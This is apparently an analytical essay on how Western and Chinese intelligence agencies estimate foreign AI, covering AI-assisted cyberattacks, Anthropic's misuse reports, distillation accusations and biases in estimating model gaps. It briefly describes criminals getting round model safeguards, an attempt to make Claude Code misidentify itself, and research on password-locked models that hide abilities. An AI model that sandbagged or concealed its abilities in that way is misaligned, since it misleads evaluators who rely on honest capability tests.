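The forecast about deceiving people has held up. In a 2026 statement to Congress, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reported that North Korean hackers were using AI to automate phishing, write fake résumés and disguise their voices in job interviews. NCSC's caution about predicting advanced uses before 2025 also fits what OpenAI, Microsoft and Google found in that period.

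The NCSC probably underestimated how much AI would help hackers move inside networks. It expected minimal uplift for the best state hackers until early 2026, but in Anthropic's account Claude did much of this work in September 2025. The uplift may still have been small in one sense, because a skilled team could have done the same work by hand with more people.

The same case nearly contradicted NCSC's May 2025 forecast that full automation was unlikely, but people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. By July 2026, models had completed whole attacks in government tests, but only on undefended simulated networks, so it is unclear whether they could do the same in an advanced operation against a real target. "Unlikely" allows for a 25% to 35% chance, so a single fully automated attack would not prove that NCSC had judged the odds badly.

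NCSC predicted more accurately how AI would spread. In May 2025 its analysts expected most groups to repurpose commercial and open-source models, and criminals to get round the safeguards on security-testing tools. On 24 November 2026 NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) traced the rise largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These frameworks, designed for legitimate testing, direct a model through the stages of an attack.

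The NCSC had also predicted that AI would improve existing methods instead of creating new kinds of attack. In November 2026 it wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It described the frameworks as fast, thorough, persistent and low-cost.

NCSC gave no count of attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the rise was 20% or fivefold. It relied on organisations reporting incidents, and people who have just read about AI hacking are more likely to look for it. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect. In May 2025 NCSC had thought it highly likely that by 2027 skilled hackers would be using AI to avoid detection. If some already do, they would be missing from the incident reports.

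Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had reported three weeks earlier that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two reports are compatible. NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, covered the year to the end of August, just before the rise began. Attackers may also have used AI more often without exploiting more flaws in total. Officials were inferring part of the change from defenders' work, such as the more than a thousand flaws that Linux kernel developers had fixed in a month. Those fixes are strong evidence that AI can find flaws, but only indirect evidence that hostile states are exploiting them.

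On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek. This fits the British timing, but it is weaker evidence than a second independent measurement would be, because British and American agencies share intelligence and often investigate the same tools. The FBI had already warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the framework then attracting the most attention, so finding Artex on a network does little to show which government, if any, was responsible.

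In its 2026 review, NCSC named countries more readily than it had in 2024. It forecast that China and Russia would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. It also judged China likely the best equipped to launch an AI-powered attack on British infrastructure, as The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported. Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, has attributed 75% of all cyber attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. No comparable figure is public for the share of attacks that use AI.

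Press coverage changed the probability wording. NCSC called it "highly likely" (80–90%) that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. In *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Guo and Li (2026) first wrote that Britain "would face" such an attack and then that AI "will probably enable" one. The first wording expresses certainty, while the second corresponds to 55–75% on the British scale.

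Guo and Li quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who dismissed the British judgment about China as grandstanding and said that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon. Guo and Li also pointed to a *Financial Times* report from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. That report is a reason to want more evidence when Anthropic accuses Chinese hackers, but it doesn't rebut the British judgment, since both sides could be using AI for offensive operations.

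The NCSC wrote that recent attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and a week later, on 1 December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The earlier warning described attacks that had already happened, while the title of the later post refers to progress in frontier models. Analysts who wait for observed operations will usually be late to notice what the best models can do.

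### An extortion case before the Senate

On 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that in August 2025 "cyber actors used an AI tool" to extort organisations by stealing their data (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, official transcript). The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

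The list closely matches a case that Anthropic had described on 27 August 2025, in which a cybercriminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, governments and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, choose which data to take, set the size of the demands and write the ransom notes.

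Gabbard did not name Anthropic, so the link is an inference, though a strong one. The August date in her testimony supports it, because Anthropic published its account that month. The trade publication The Hacker News dated the operation itself to July, so whoever drafted the testimony seems to have used the publication date. The agencies may have checked the case against their own intelligence, but Gabbard said nothing beyond what Anthropic had already made public.

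In her delivered statement, Gabbard did not attribute the extortion to any country, and Anthropic did not either. Yet Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called it "China-run" and presented this as part of her testimony. The reporter may have confused it with the spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November, or with another case in the August report, in which a Chinese group used Claude against Vietnamese targets.

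Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" when one claim arrives through several channels and appears to have several sources. Here a company report, testimony by the head of American intelligence and a news story probably amount to one source, which described a criminal. A reader who found all three could conclude that three sources had confirmed a Chinese operation.

Her choice of example is also curious, because the November case involved an alleged Chinese state group and would have illustrated a foreign threat much better. The public record does not show why she did not use it. The agencies may have doubted Anthropic's attribution, wanted to protect an investigation or preferred not to accuse China publicly at the time.

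### What the American reports omit

The U.S. Intelligence Community's written threat assessment of March 2026 does not mention AI in its section on cyber threats. That section discusses hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as ransomware groups, and calls China the most active and persistent threat. The assessment covers AI hacking in a separate section on technology, in half a sentence about AI's "potential" to influence offensive and defensive operations.

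The most plausible explanation for the omission is that the drafters treated AI as a technology and left it to the technology section. Lack of time can't explain it, because the cyber section includes an attack by an Iran-linked group on 11 March, three days before the agencies' cut-off date and four months after Anthropic's report. The agencies also had a view on the subject, as Gabbard told the Senate on their behalf four days after the cut-off that AI would "likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain".

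DIA was more specific in its director's written testimony to a House subcommittee. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, Adams wrote that Russian hackers "are incorporating recent developments in large-language models and generative AI" into offensive operations. He stated this as fact, but judged only that it "probably" will improve Russia's ability to automate operations against American networks. He gave no examples, so readers can't tell whether DIA meant the program that Google found in Ukraine or something secret.

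His passage on Chinese hacking is longer but does not mention AI. It describes Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has stolen data from telecommunications and other networks since at least 2021, and Volt Typhoon, which has been placing itself inside American infrastructure since at least 2019, probably to disrupt services in a crisis. Adams thought China would very likely keep developing access to useful networks. Elsewhere in the statement, he wrote that China seeks to dominate AI and other technologies and that the PLA is striving to integrate advanced technology. In a chapter on future warfare, he wrote that "state and nonstate cyberactors" have used generative AI for malicious operations, but he did not name any country.

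In the statement, DIA reported AI use by Russian and North Korean hackers but not by Chinese hackers. This omission does not show that Chinese hackers do not use AI. DIA may have had better evidence about Russia, whose operations in Ukraine many Western governments and companies follow closely. It may also have had evidence about China that it could not reveal without exposing a source. Reviewers of an unclassified text can remove a sentence for reasons unrelated to its truth. The drafters may also have thought that two long-running campaigns were more important than the tools behind them.

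DIA's silence is therefore weak evidence that Chinese state hackers don't regularly use AI. As a rough calculation, suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that they do, and that DIA would mention this publicly half the time if it were true and never if it were false. After reading a statement that doesn't mention it, the reader should still be 82% sure (0.45 out of 0.55). The silence would be much stronger evidence if DIA had promised to list every country whose hackers use AI, but it made no such promise.

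The omission in the DIA statement is somewhat more informative than the one in the threat assessment, because Adams did discuss AI when writing about two other countries' hackers. But his passage on Iranian hacking also doesn't mention AI, although Google had found a year earlier that Iranian groups were the heaviest government-backed users of Gemini.

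## How Britain, other allies and China estimate foreign AI

The United States publishes far more about foreign AI than its allies do, and China publishes nothing comparable to the Annual Threat Assessment. The allies' documents can still be used to check American judgments if they rest on independent evidence.

### The British arrangement

Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, studies foreign weapons and armed forces. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, in the Cabinet Office, combines reporting from all the intelligence agencies into assessments for the prime minister and senior colleagues. Neither regularly publishes judgments about foreign AI.

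The Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC), which the Ministry of Defence set up in January 2022, compares Britain's strengths with those of its rivals. Policy Exchange, a London think tank that had campaigned for such an office, gives its history in *The MoD’s newly independent ‘net assessment’ capability can make a huge difference* (2022). SONAC reports directly to the defence secretary and runs wargames and "red teams", groups that challenge the ministry's own plans. The ministry's *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State’s Office* describes this work as "informed by Defence Intelligence", so SONAC relies at least partly on the ministry's existing analysts for facts about rivals.

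In October 2022, SONAC's first director, Rob Johnson, explained its method in oral evidence printed in the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022). His staff compared each side's military strength, political and social cohesion, diplomatic isolation, resilience, economic strength, science base and ability to gather and understand information. He warned against exaggerating today's threats or projecting them into the future.

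Johnson also told the committee that Russia and China had "invested in mass over technological advance", though he may have been thinking mainly of the Russian army, since he turned immediately to its failures in Ukraine. About an hour later in the same session, Nicholas Joad, the ministry's director of science and technology, said that China had "invested very much in AI" and that its progress on hypersonic weapons had slightly surprised some people. The two officials, from the same ministry, still gave opposite impressions of Chinese technology, and neither offered a figure.

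The ministry's published work on AI came from elsewhere. In March 2024 its AI unit and the Foreign Office commissioned a short scoping study, RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, on the strategic risks and opportunities that military AI might create, rather than on how good any country's AI is. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) states that the capabilities of AI models are doubling every four months, but that figure applies to AI in general.

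Someone could combine that number with UK AISI's finding that open-weight Chinese models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking. If "capabilities" means the length of task a model can complete, the best closed models could handle tasks two to three times as long as the Chinese models can. A net assessor would want that sort of comparison for particular military jobs. SONAC may have made one, but no SONAC assessment of foreign AI is public.

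In July 2025, four months after Pete Hegseth closed the American office, a member of parliament asked whether the defence secretary planned to abolish the British one, SONAC. Luke Pollard, then a junior defence minister, answered no in *Public Appointments* (Pollard, 2025). He said that SONAC had about thirty staff, more than twice as many as its American counterpart before the closure, and would continue its long-term net assessments. A new strategic adviser, Malcolm Chalmers, would set its tasks but not manage its staff. In a second answer, Pollard said that Chalmers was not a direct replacement for SONAC's director but would have many of the same responsibilities. It is unclear how many of the thirty staff compare countries and how many challenge the ministry's plans.

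Britain's 2025 defence review called for a new charter for Defence Intelligence and closer integration with the other intelligence agencies, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain’s new Strategic Defence Review published*. By June 2026 the Ministry of Defence had launched the Military Intelligence Services and a counter-intelligence unit (Carns, 2026, *Strategic Defence Review*).

### Canada: own evidence on hackers, less on AI

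The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, judged in its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* that China's cyber programme was "second to none" in scale, skill and ambition among Canada's adversaries. That comparison includes Russia and Iran but not the United States. The assessment uses information available up to 20 September 2024.

The centre judged that AI was "almost certainly" lowering the barriers to malicious hacking. It also thought skilled hackers would almost certainly try to misuse AI in new ways over the next two years, including by automating parts of an attack. The campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 fits that forecast, though the forecast was easy to meet because it required only an attempt. The centre also judged that well-resourced states were very likely using AI to sort the bulk data they collect.

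The centre says it drew on secret intelligence, public reporting and what its parent agency sees while defending government networks. From that defensive work it learned, better than it could have from any American report, that Chinese hackers had compromised at least 20 networks of federal agencies and departments in four years. The passages on AI contain nothing so specific. In one, the centre writes that China, Russia, Iran and Israel had "reportedly" used AI-generated material in influence operations, which suggests that it was relying on other people's accounts.

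Readers who compare allied reports also have to check how each country defines its probability words. For a 76% chance, a Canadian analyst writes "very likely" and an American writes "likely". On the British scale, 76% falls in the gap between "likely" and "highly likely", so a British analyst has to move the number up or down.

### The Netherlands: a judgment Washington had not published

In its annual report of April 2026, the Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, judged that China was now "probably" on an equal footing with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. This went further than the American threat assessment of 2025, which called China's capabilities formidable without declaring parity, according to The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*. The article's headline omits the word "probably", though its text includes it.

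MIVD linked China's improvement to a reorganisation in 2024, when the PLA brought its hacking units' technical skills together. It also reported that several teams within one PLA unit had competed in 2025 to find flaws in the same type of edge device, such as a router or firewall. According to The Record, Western public intelligence reporting had not included such details about PLA units before. The details suggest that the Dutch, or a partner that let them publish the material, had collected intelligence from inside or close to the PLA.

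The parity judgment is harder to assess because it compares China with the United States, and the Dutch can see only part of what American hackers can do. MIVD also thought defenders probably detect only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. If so, MIVD was judging Chinese skill from an incomplete sample and had to infer how much was missing.

Parity in hacking also does not imply parity in AI. In its chapter on China, MIVD mentions AI only as one of the "military trump cards" that China prioritises, alongside quantum technology and biotechnology. It is more definite about Russia, saying that Russian hackers work at high speed partly because they can automate some of their attacks, including with AI. In 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency likewise reported AI use by Russian hackers but not by Chinese ones. The two services may have observed the same thing separately,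 or one may have passed its reports to the other.

Dutch agencies have found hackers themselves before. *Threat against the Netherlands remains high, uncertainty regarding world order* (2025), from the civilian service AIVD, describes their first direct public attribution of a cyberattack to the Chinese state. The target was a Dutch defence network, and a later investigation found that the same campaign had infected at least 20,000 devices worldwide. In 2024 the two services also identified a Russian group that was not publicly known, which they named Laundry Bear. Their judgment on hacking therefore deserves some independent weight, but they have added almost nothing in public about the quality of Chinese AI models.

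### Japan and Taiwan

Japan's defence white papers cover Chinese military AI mostly through public events. Editions from around 2020 cite a flight of 200 drones in May 2018 by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. That example repeats the company's own announcement, so it is independent of American reporting but not of Chinese publicity. The yearly China reports from the defence ministry's research institute are more useful. One of them, *China's Military Strategy in the New Era* (2020), traces the PLA's thinking about "intelligentized" warfare largely from Chinese texts. It provides a check on American readings of those texts, but it covers Chinese doctrine rather than working systems.

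In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported its own tests of five Chinese chatbots. It warned that they collected too much personal data, gave politically biased answers and could produce code for attacks. The tests measured how dangerous the models are to use, which does not show how close they are to the best American model.

### When several agencies agree

Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that some claim about Chinese AI is true, and that an agency is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. After one report, the reader should be 75% sure. After five reports from agencies with separate evidence, the reader should be 99.6% sure (odds of 3⁵, or 243, to 1). But if four of the agencies are repeating the fifth, the reader should still be only 75% sure.

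In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning that frontier models would transform hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The warning is a single text signed by five governments. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) endorsed it in a statement and added that AI could cut defenders' time to respond from days or weeks to hours. Canada had already signed the joint warning, so a reader could easily count its view twice.

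The signatories' agreement is some evidence, because each agency could have refused to sign and presumably some of its experts read the draft. It would be much stronger evidence if the agencies had written down their judgments separately before comparing them. Intelligence services may do this in private, but the published texts contain only the agreed version.

The agencies also get information from the same few companies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says it tracks frontier AI by working with AI vendors and through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected defenders access to its Mythos model. Britain and the United States get much of their evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An exaggeration by one company could therefore reach several governments.

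That dependence also lets Washington control what its allies can measure. In June 2026 the Trump administration took steps to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model, according to IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat*. An ally without access to the best American models can download and test a Chinese model, but cannot work out how far that model lags behind the American ones.

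Some Europeans now have a stronger reason to want their own estimates. Ukrinform's *Danish intelligence names U.S. as potential security threat* reports that Denmark's military intelligence service said the United States uses its economic and technological strength as a tool of power, including against allies. AIVD (2026) called the growth in cooperation between European services a tipping point. The AIVD more than doubled its contributions to the European Union's joint intelligence analysis in 2025, according to Security Management's *Jaarverslag AIVD wereld vol conflict en botsende belangen*. The Dutch defence minister still called foreign partnerships crucial in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a written exchange with parliament, and said that the services weigh each partner against legal criteria. More European sharing would reduce reliance on Washington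 but make European reports less independent of each other.

### The view from Beijing

China's last general statement on the military balance, its 2019 defence white paper, acknowledged that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and faced a growing technological "generation gap". It described the United States as pursuing "absolute military superiority" through innovation. Like its American equivalents, it did not quantify the gap in AI.

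PLA authors based much of their early view of military AI on American plans. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS report, Elsa Kania found that they had closely studied the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort announced in 2014 to regain a military edge through technologies such as autonomous systems. They feared that it would open a new gap just as China was closing the old one. Gregory Allen likewise found in 2018 that Chinese officials knew the American policy debate well. They had ample public material to draw on, including three White House reports on AI from late 2016.

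Chinese authors have usually put the United States ahead in advanced chips, basic research, software platforms and top talent. The American military also has more combat experience, which provides data as well as lessons. In the PLA journals that RAND studied, engineers complained of a shortage of real-world data. The PLA is trying to make up for this, and MIVD says that the PLA, which has fought little, is very interested in Russia's experience in Ukraine. MIVD adds that this part of the two countries' cooperation has become steadily more important to China. Russian officers can presumably tell their Chinese colleagues things about Western-supplied systems that are not in any Pentagon strategy.

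State research institutes mostly rely on counts. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, counted 1,328 large language models worldwide and attributed 44% to the United States and 36% to China. The count weights a frontier model and a minor copy equally, so it has the same weakness as Ding's early index.

Pessimistic Chinese assessments can also disappear from public view. In January 2022 a Peking University institute concluded that China trailed the United States in important technologies, including AI, and would lose more if the two countries cut their technological ties. The report disappeared from the institute's website within days. Foreign readers may therefore see too few pessimistic assessments, although PLA engineers who want funding have a reason to keep writing about weaknesses.

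Chinese media often use Western measurements of the current gap in civilian AI. The 3% gap that China Daily reported in October 2026 came from Bloomberg Intelligence. Huxiu translated CNAS's report on the AI race under a headline that called it a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground on two fronts. If an American official then cites the Chinese coverage as a sign of Beijing's confidence, the official is treating an American estimate as Chinese evidence.

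### Mistakes on both sides

American and Chinese analysts are tempted to treat each other's plans as accomplished facts. Americans did this with China's goals for 2030. A Chinese analyst could have done the same with Replicator, the Pentagon's August 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon had delivered hundreds by the deadline, so a Chinese estimate that listed thousands for 2025 would have been too high by perhaps a factor of ten.

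Each side also tends to see the other as better coordinated than it is. MIVD describes a "whole of society approach" in which Chinese law obliges every citizen and company to help the intelligence services. Yet in the same report, MIVD describes teams in one PLA unit competing to find flaws in the same equipment. The PLA may encourage this competition, but it could equally be duplicated work. Chinese state media similarly treat Anthropic's reported help to the National Security Agency as proof that Western countries are turning AI into a weapon, although one company's contract doesn't show that those countries share a plan.

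These errors can reinforce each other. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used China's ambitions to argue for more American spending, and PLA authors had used the Third Offset Strategy to argue for more Chinese effort. The extra spending then gives the other side's analysts real activity to report, which makes the original overestimate harder to spot.

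## 2026: what the agencies say and what they cannot see

The U.S. Intelligence Community's main public judgment of Chinese AI in 2026 is two sentences in the AI section of its March threat assessment. The agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. They added that China is "driving AI adoption at scale", at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

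In the agencies' wording, those four assets explain only how China spreads the use of AI. The agencies gave no separate reason for calling China the most capable competitor. Few people would dispute the ranking, since no third country had models as strong as China's, but the agencies did not say how large the gap was.

The agencies also dropped the probability wording they used in 2025, when they wrote that China "almost certainly" has a strategy to overtake the United States. In 2026 they wrote that it aims to do so. The AI section contains none of the official probability terms, although the agencies used "probably" two pages earlier in their estimate of al-Qaida's membership. Leaving out "almost certainly" makes sense because Beijing announced the goal itself. In the military passage, the agencies wrote that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts,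 but they named neither the conflicts nor the armies, so readers can't tell whether the passage concerns an adversary.

A secret version may give the size of the gap, since the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more detail in a classified setting. The public assessment's intended focus on threats "primarily during the next year" is a weak reason to leave it out, because the gap changes within months and the agencies looked much further ahead on missiles.

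### Missiles by the hundred

They projected that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, which works out at about 20% a year. The forecast covers China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan together. For China alone, DIA gives counts by type. Adams, its director, listed the holdings of the PLA Rocket Force in his 2026 statement to Congress:

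| Type of missile | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 900 | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 500 | 550 |
| Intercontinental ballistic | 400 | 400 |
| Ground-launched cruise | 400 | 300 |
| Total | 3,500 | 3,450 |

Most of these missiles could not reach the continental United States, so the table can't be compared directly with the 3,000. The counts are also less certain than they look, because DIA rounds them and gives no margin of error. An unchanged number may mean that China added no missiles or that analysts had no new evidence. Still, the table shows roughly how large the force is, what it consists of and which parts are growing.

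DIA's estimate of Chinese military spending would be a better model for AI, because China describes both its spending and its AI in its own terms. China announced a military budget of $253 billion for 2025. Adams put the true figure at $325 billion to $400 billion, 28% to 58% higher, and explained that the official budget leaves out items such as subsidies to defence companies.

An AI estimate could follow the same steps. The agencies could start with a Chinese company's reported test scores, correct them with CAISI's tests, and give a range of months for the lag. They would then have to say how much unreleased models might change that estimate. That last step requires judgment, but so does estimating hidden subsidies.

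Critics outside government had other complaints. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) argued that the agencies underestimated America's adversaries and hedged on current cyber operations, the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis, and Europe. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that generally favours a harder line on China. They praised the technology section for treating AI as a way for adversaries to strengthen their operations and for linking it to the defence of critical infrastructure. The praise seems generous, because the AI section did not mention infrastructure. Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI might not have pleased critics who wanted a stronger warning, since it could have shown that China was further behind than they feared.

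### The distillation advisory

The agencies made their most specific public claims about Chinese AI in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence, and the FBI. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

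According to the three agencies, the companies reached the American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and through premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. When one route was blocked, the companies' software switched to another. The companies collected the models' written reasoning as well as their answers, and checked the quality of both in case the American companies had tampered with them. MiniMax also tried to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

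Some of this must have come from the American companies. Anthropic had reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. But the September advisory also covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, and none of these companies can see the others' traffic. So the agencies either combined several companies' records or collected evidence of their own, but they did not say which.

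The dates in the passage on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, because DeepSeek kept updating both, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after even the period they gave. The only listed models old enough to have helped train the original R1 are versions of GPT-4, none of which was a reasoning model. So the list does little to explain the release that surprised Washington, although it may be incomplete.

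The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released free for anyone to use, so training on its output is hardly evidence of theft.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide to importance here. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to its own paper, so ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. Companies use such data mainly in the later stages of training, though, when a small number of good examples can matter a great deal. One of those stages for R1 used about 800,000 examples, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, twenty times as many.

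The three agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Buying that data would have been fairly cheap. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 price for text written by its mid-sized models, ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000, less than 3% of the published figure. DeepSeek saved more by using research that American companies had already paid for.

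Chinese officials have given two answers that are hard to reconcile. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department still told American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, and TechRadar quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. They have a point, because American companies also distil models, usually their own, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use. Beijing could defend the technique and still deny the fraud, but "pure slander" suggests that nothing happened.

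People who know the subject disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A test of hacking ability provides some evidence for the second view. In Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to a restricted American model at building complete attacks. American companies block advanced hacking requests from ordinary customers, so Z.ai could hardly have copied that skill directly. Distillation may still have helped indirectly, since the agencies say Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and models that are better at programming in general are also better at hacking.

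The answer affects forecasts more than current scores. A distilled model is as capable as its tests show, wherever its training data came from. But if Chinese companies depend on American models, their lag should grow when American companies get better at cutting them off. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last for this reason. If the lag stays the same after a real crackdown, the "core" claim was probably wrong.

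### Unreleased models in both countries

Chinese companies give away many of their best models, but foreign governments can't download one that a company is still training or has decided to keep. CAISI acknowledges this limit by labeling its May 2026 chart as covering "publicly released" models. An analyst who treats the best public model as the best in China will underestimate Chinese ability. For companies that compete by releasing quickly, the error is probably a few weeks. It could be much larger for a state laboratory, or for a company the government has ordered to withhold its models.

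American companies hold models back too, which makes China look closer to the United States than it is. If the public models are *L* months apart, American companies finish theirs *a* months before release and Chinese companies finish theirs *c* months before release, then

true lag = *L* + *a* − *c*

If the measured lag is six months, the American delay is four months and the Chinese delay is one month, the true lag is nine months. If the two delays are reversed, the true lag is three months. The unknown delays can therefore matter as much as the choice of benchmarks.

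Finding out *c* takes espionage, but the government could find out *a* by asking American companies to report the test scores and completion dates of unreleased models in confidence. CAISI already sees some models before release. The rules on contact between intelligence analysts and American companies make it hard to get those results to the people who write about China. Some separation is sensible because intelligence agencies could abuse information they collect on American companies, but a short, standard report from CAISI would avoid most of that risk.

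### Secret military versions

A PLA unit could download an open-weight model, train it further on radar recordings or captured documents, and run it on a closed network. Tests of the public model would not show what the extra training had added. The CSET researchers who counted PLA contracts acknowledged a similar limit.

Analysts who rely on public evidence will usually underestimate how widely the PLA uses AI and how good its models are at military tasks. Those tempted to correct for this by assuming the worst may overestimate the models instead, because a secret model can also be worse than a public one. Armed forces take time to approve software and may still be running last year's version after companies have released a newer one.

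One remedy is to build the suspected system, as researchers at Berkeley did on a small scale with the destroyer dataset. A government could do it better by training an open-weight Chinese model on its own secret radar data and measuring the improvement. The experiment would show what the PLA could have, but intelligence officers would still need to find out whether the PLA has it.

### Concealment and boasting

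Some American agencies already consider the risk of deception when they set a confidence level. In AI, the direction of the error depends on the kind of deception. Analysts will overestimate a company's models if it exaggerates test scores, and underestimate its country's compute if it hides smuggled chips. Hiding chips and distillation also makes Chinese engineers look more efficient than they are, because their models appear to have taken fewer resources to build.

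Governments can check exaggerated scores of open-weight models by repeating the tests. It is harder to discover an ability that a developer has deliberately hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability. An evaluator with a model's weights can try this, but one who can only use the model through a company's website can't. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has hidden an ability in this way, and a company that sells its model has little reason to make it seem less capable than it is.

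### Skills and pressure

A shortage of technologists, which worried the House Intelligence Committee in 2020, can make estimates too low or too high. An analyst who can't follow a technical paper may overlook an important new method, but may also believe a company's boasts or mistake a routine product for a breakthrough. Underestimates are probably more common when the technology is new, as with DeepSeek's papers in 2024, and overestimates when it is fashionable.

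Pressure to give superiors the answer they want has a more predictable effect, because analysts usually know what that answer is. It tends to make estimates too low when superiors are defending export controls and too high when they want more spending on American AI. Both sides in the 2025 dispute over the National Intelligence Council acknowledged the danger.

The foreword to the 2026 threat assessment raises some concern about political influence, because it credits falling migration to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", which reads more like a campaign speech than an intelligence judgment. This is only weak evidence that politics shaped the AI section, whose claims about China are cautious and in line with earlier years.

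Governments can reduce such pressure by choosing the measure before anyone knows the result, as CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They can also record forecasts and score them later. Suppose the agencies made ten forecasts about Chinese AI, each with a probability of about 70%. The forecasters probably exaggerated if only three came true and were probably too cautious if all ten did, although ten cases are too few to be sure. It would also help if officials who run a policy did not write the estimate of whether it works.

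### What spies, intercepts and satellites could add

Little is public about the results of the president's June 2026 order to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI. Research on how to verify international AI agreements gives a good idea of what is possible, because inspectors and intelligence officers face many of the same problems.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs or data centres. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five depend on inspections or on special rules for chips. Without a treaty, an intelligence agency can use only the first five methods and whatever information it can steal.

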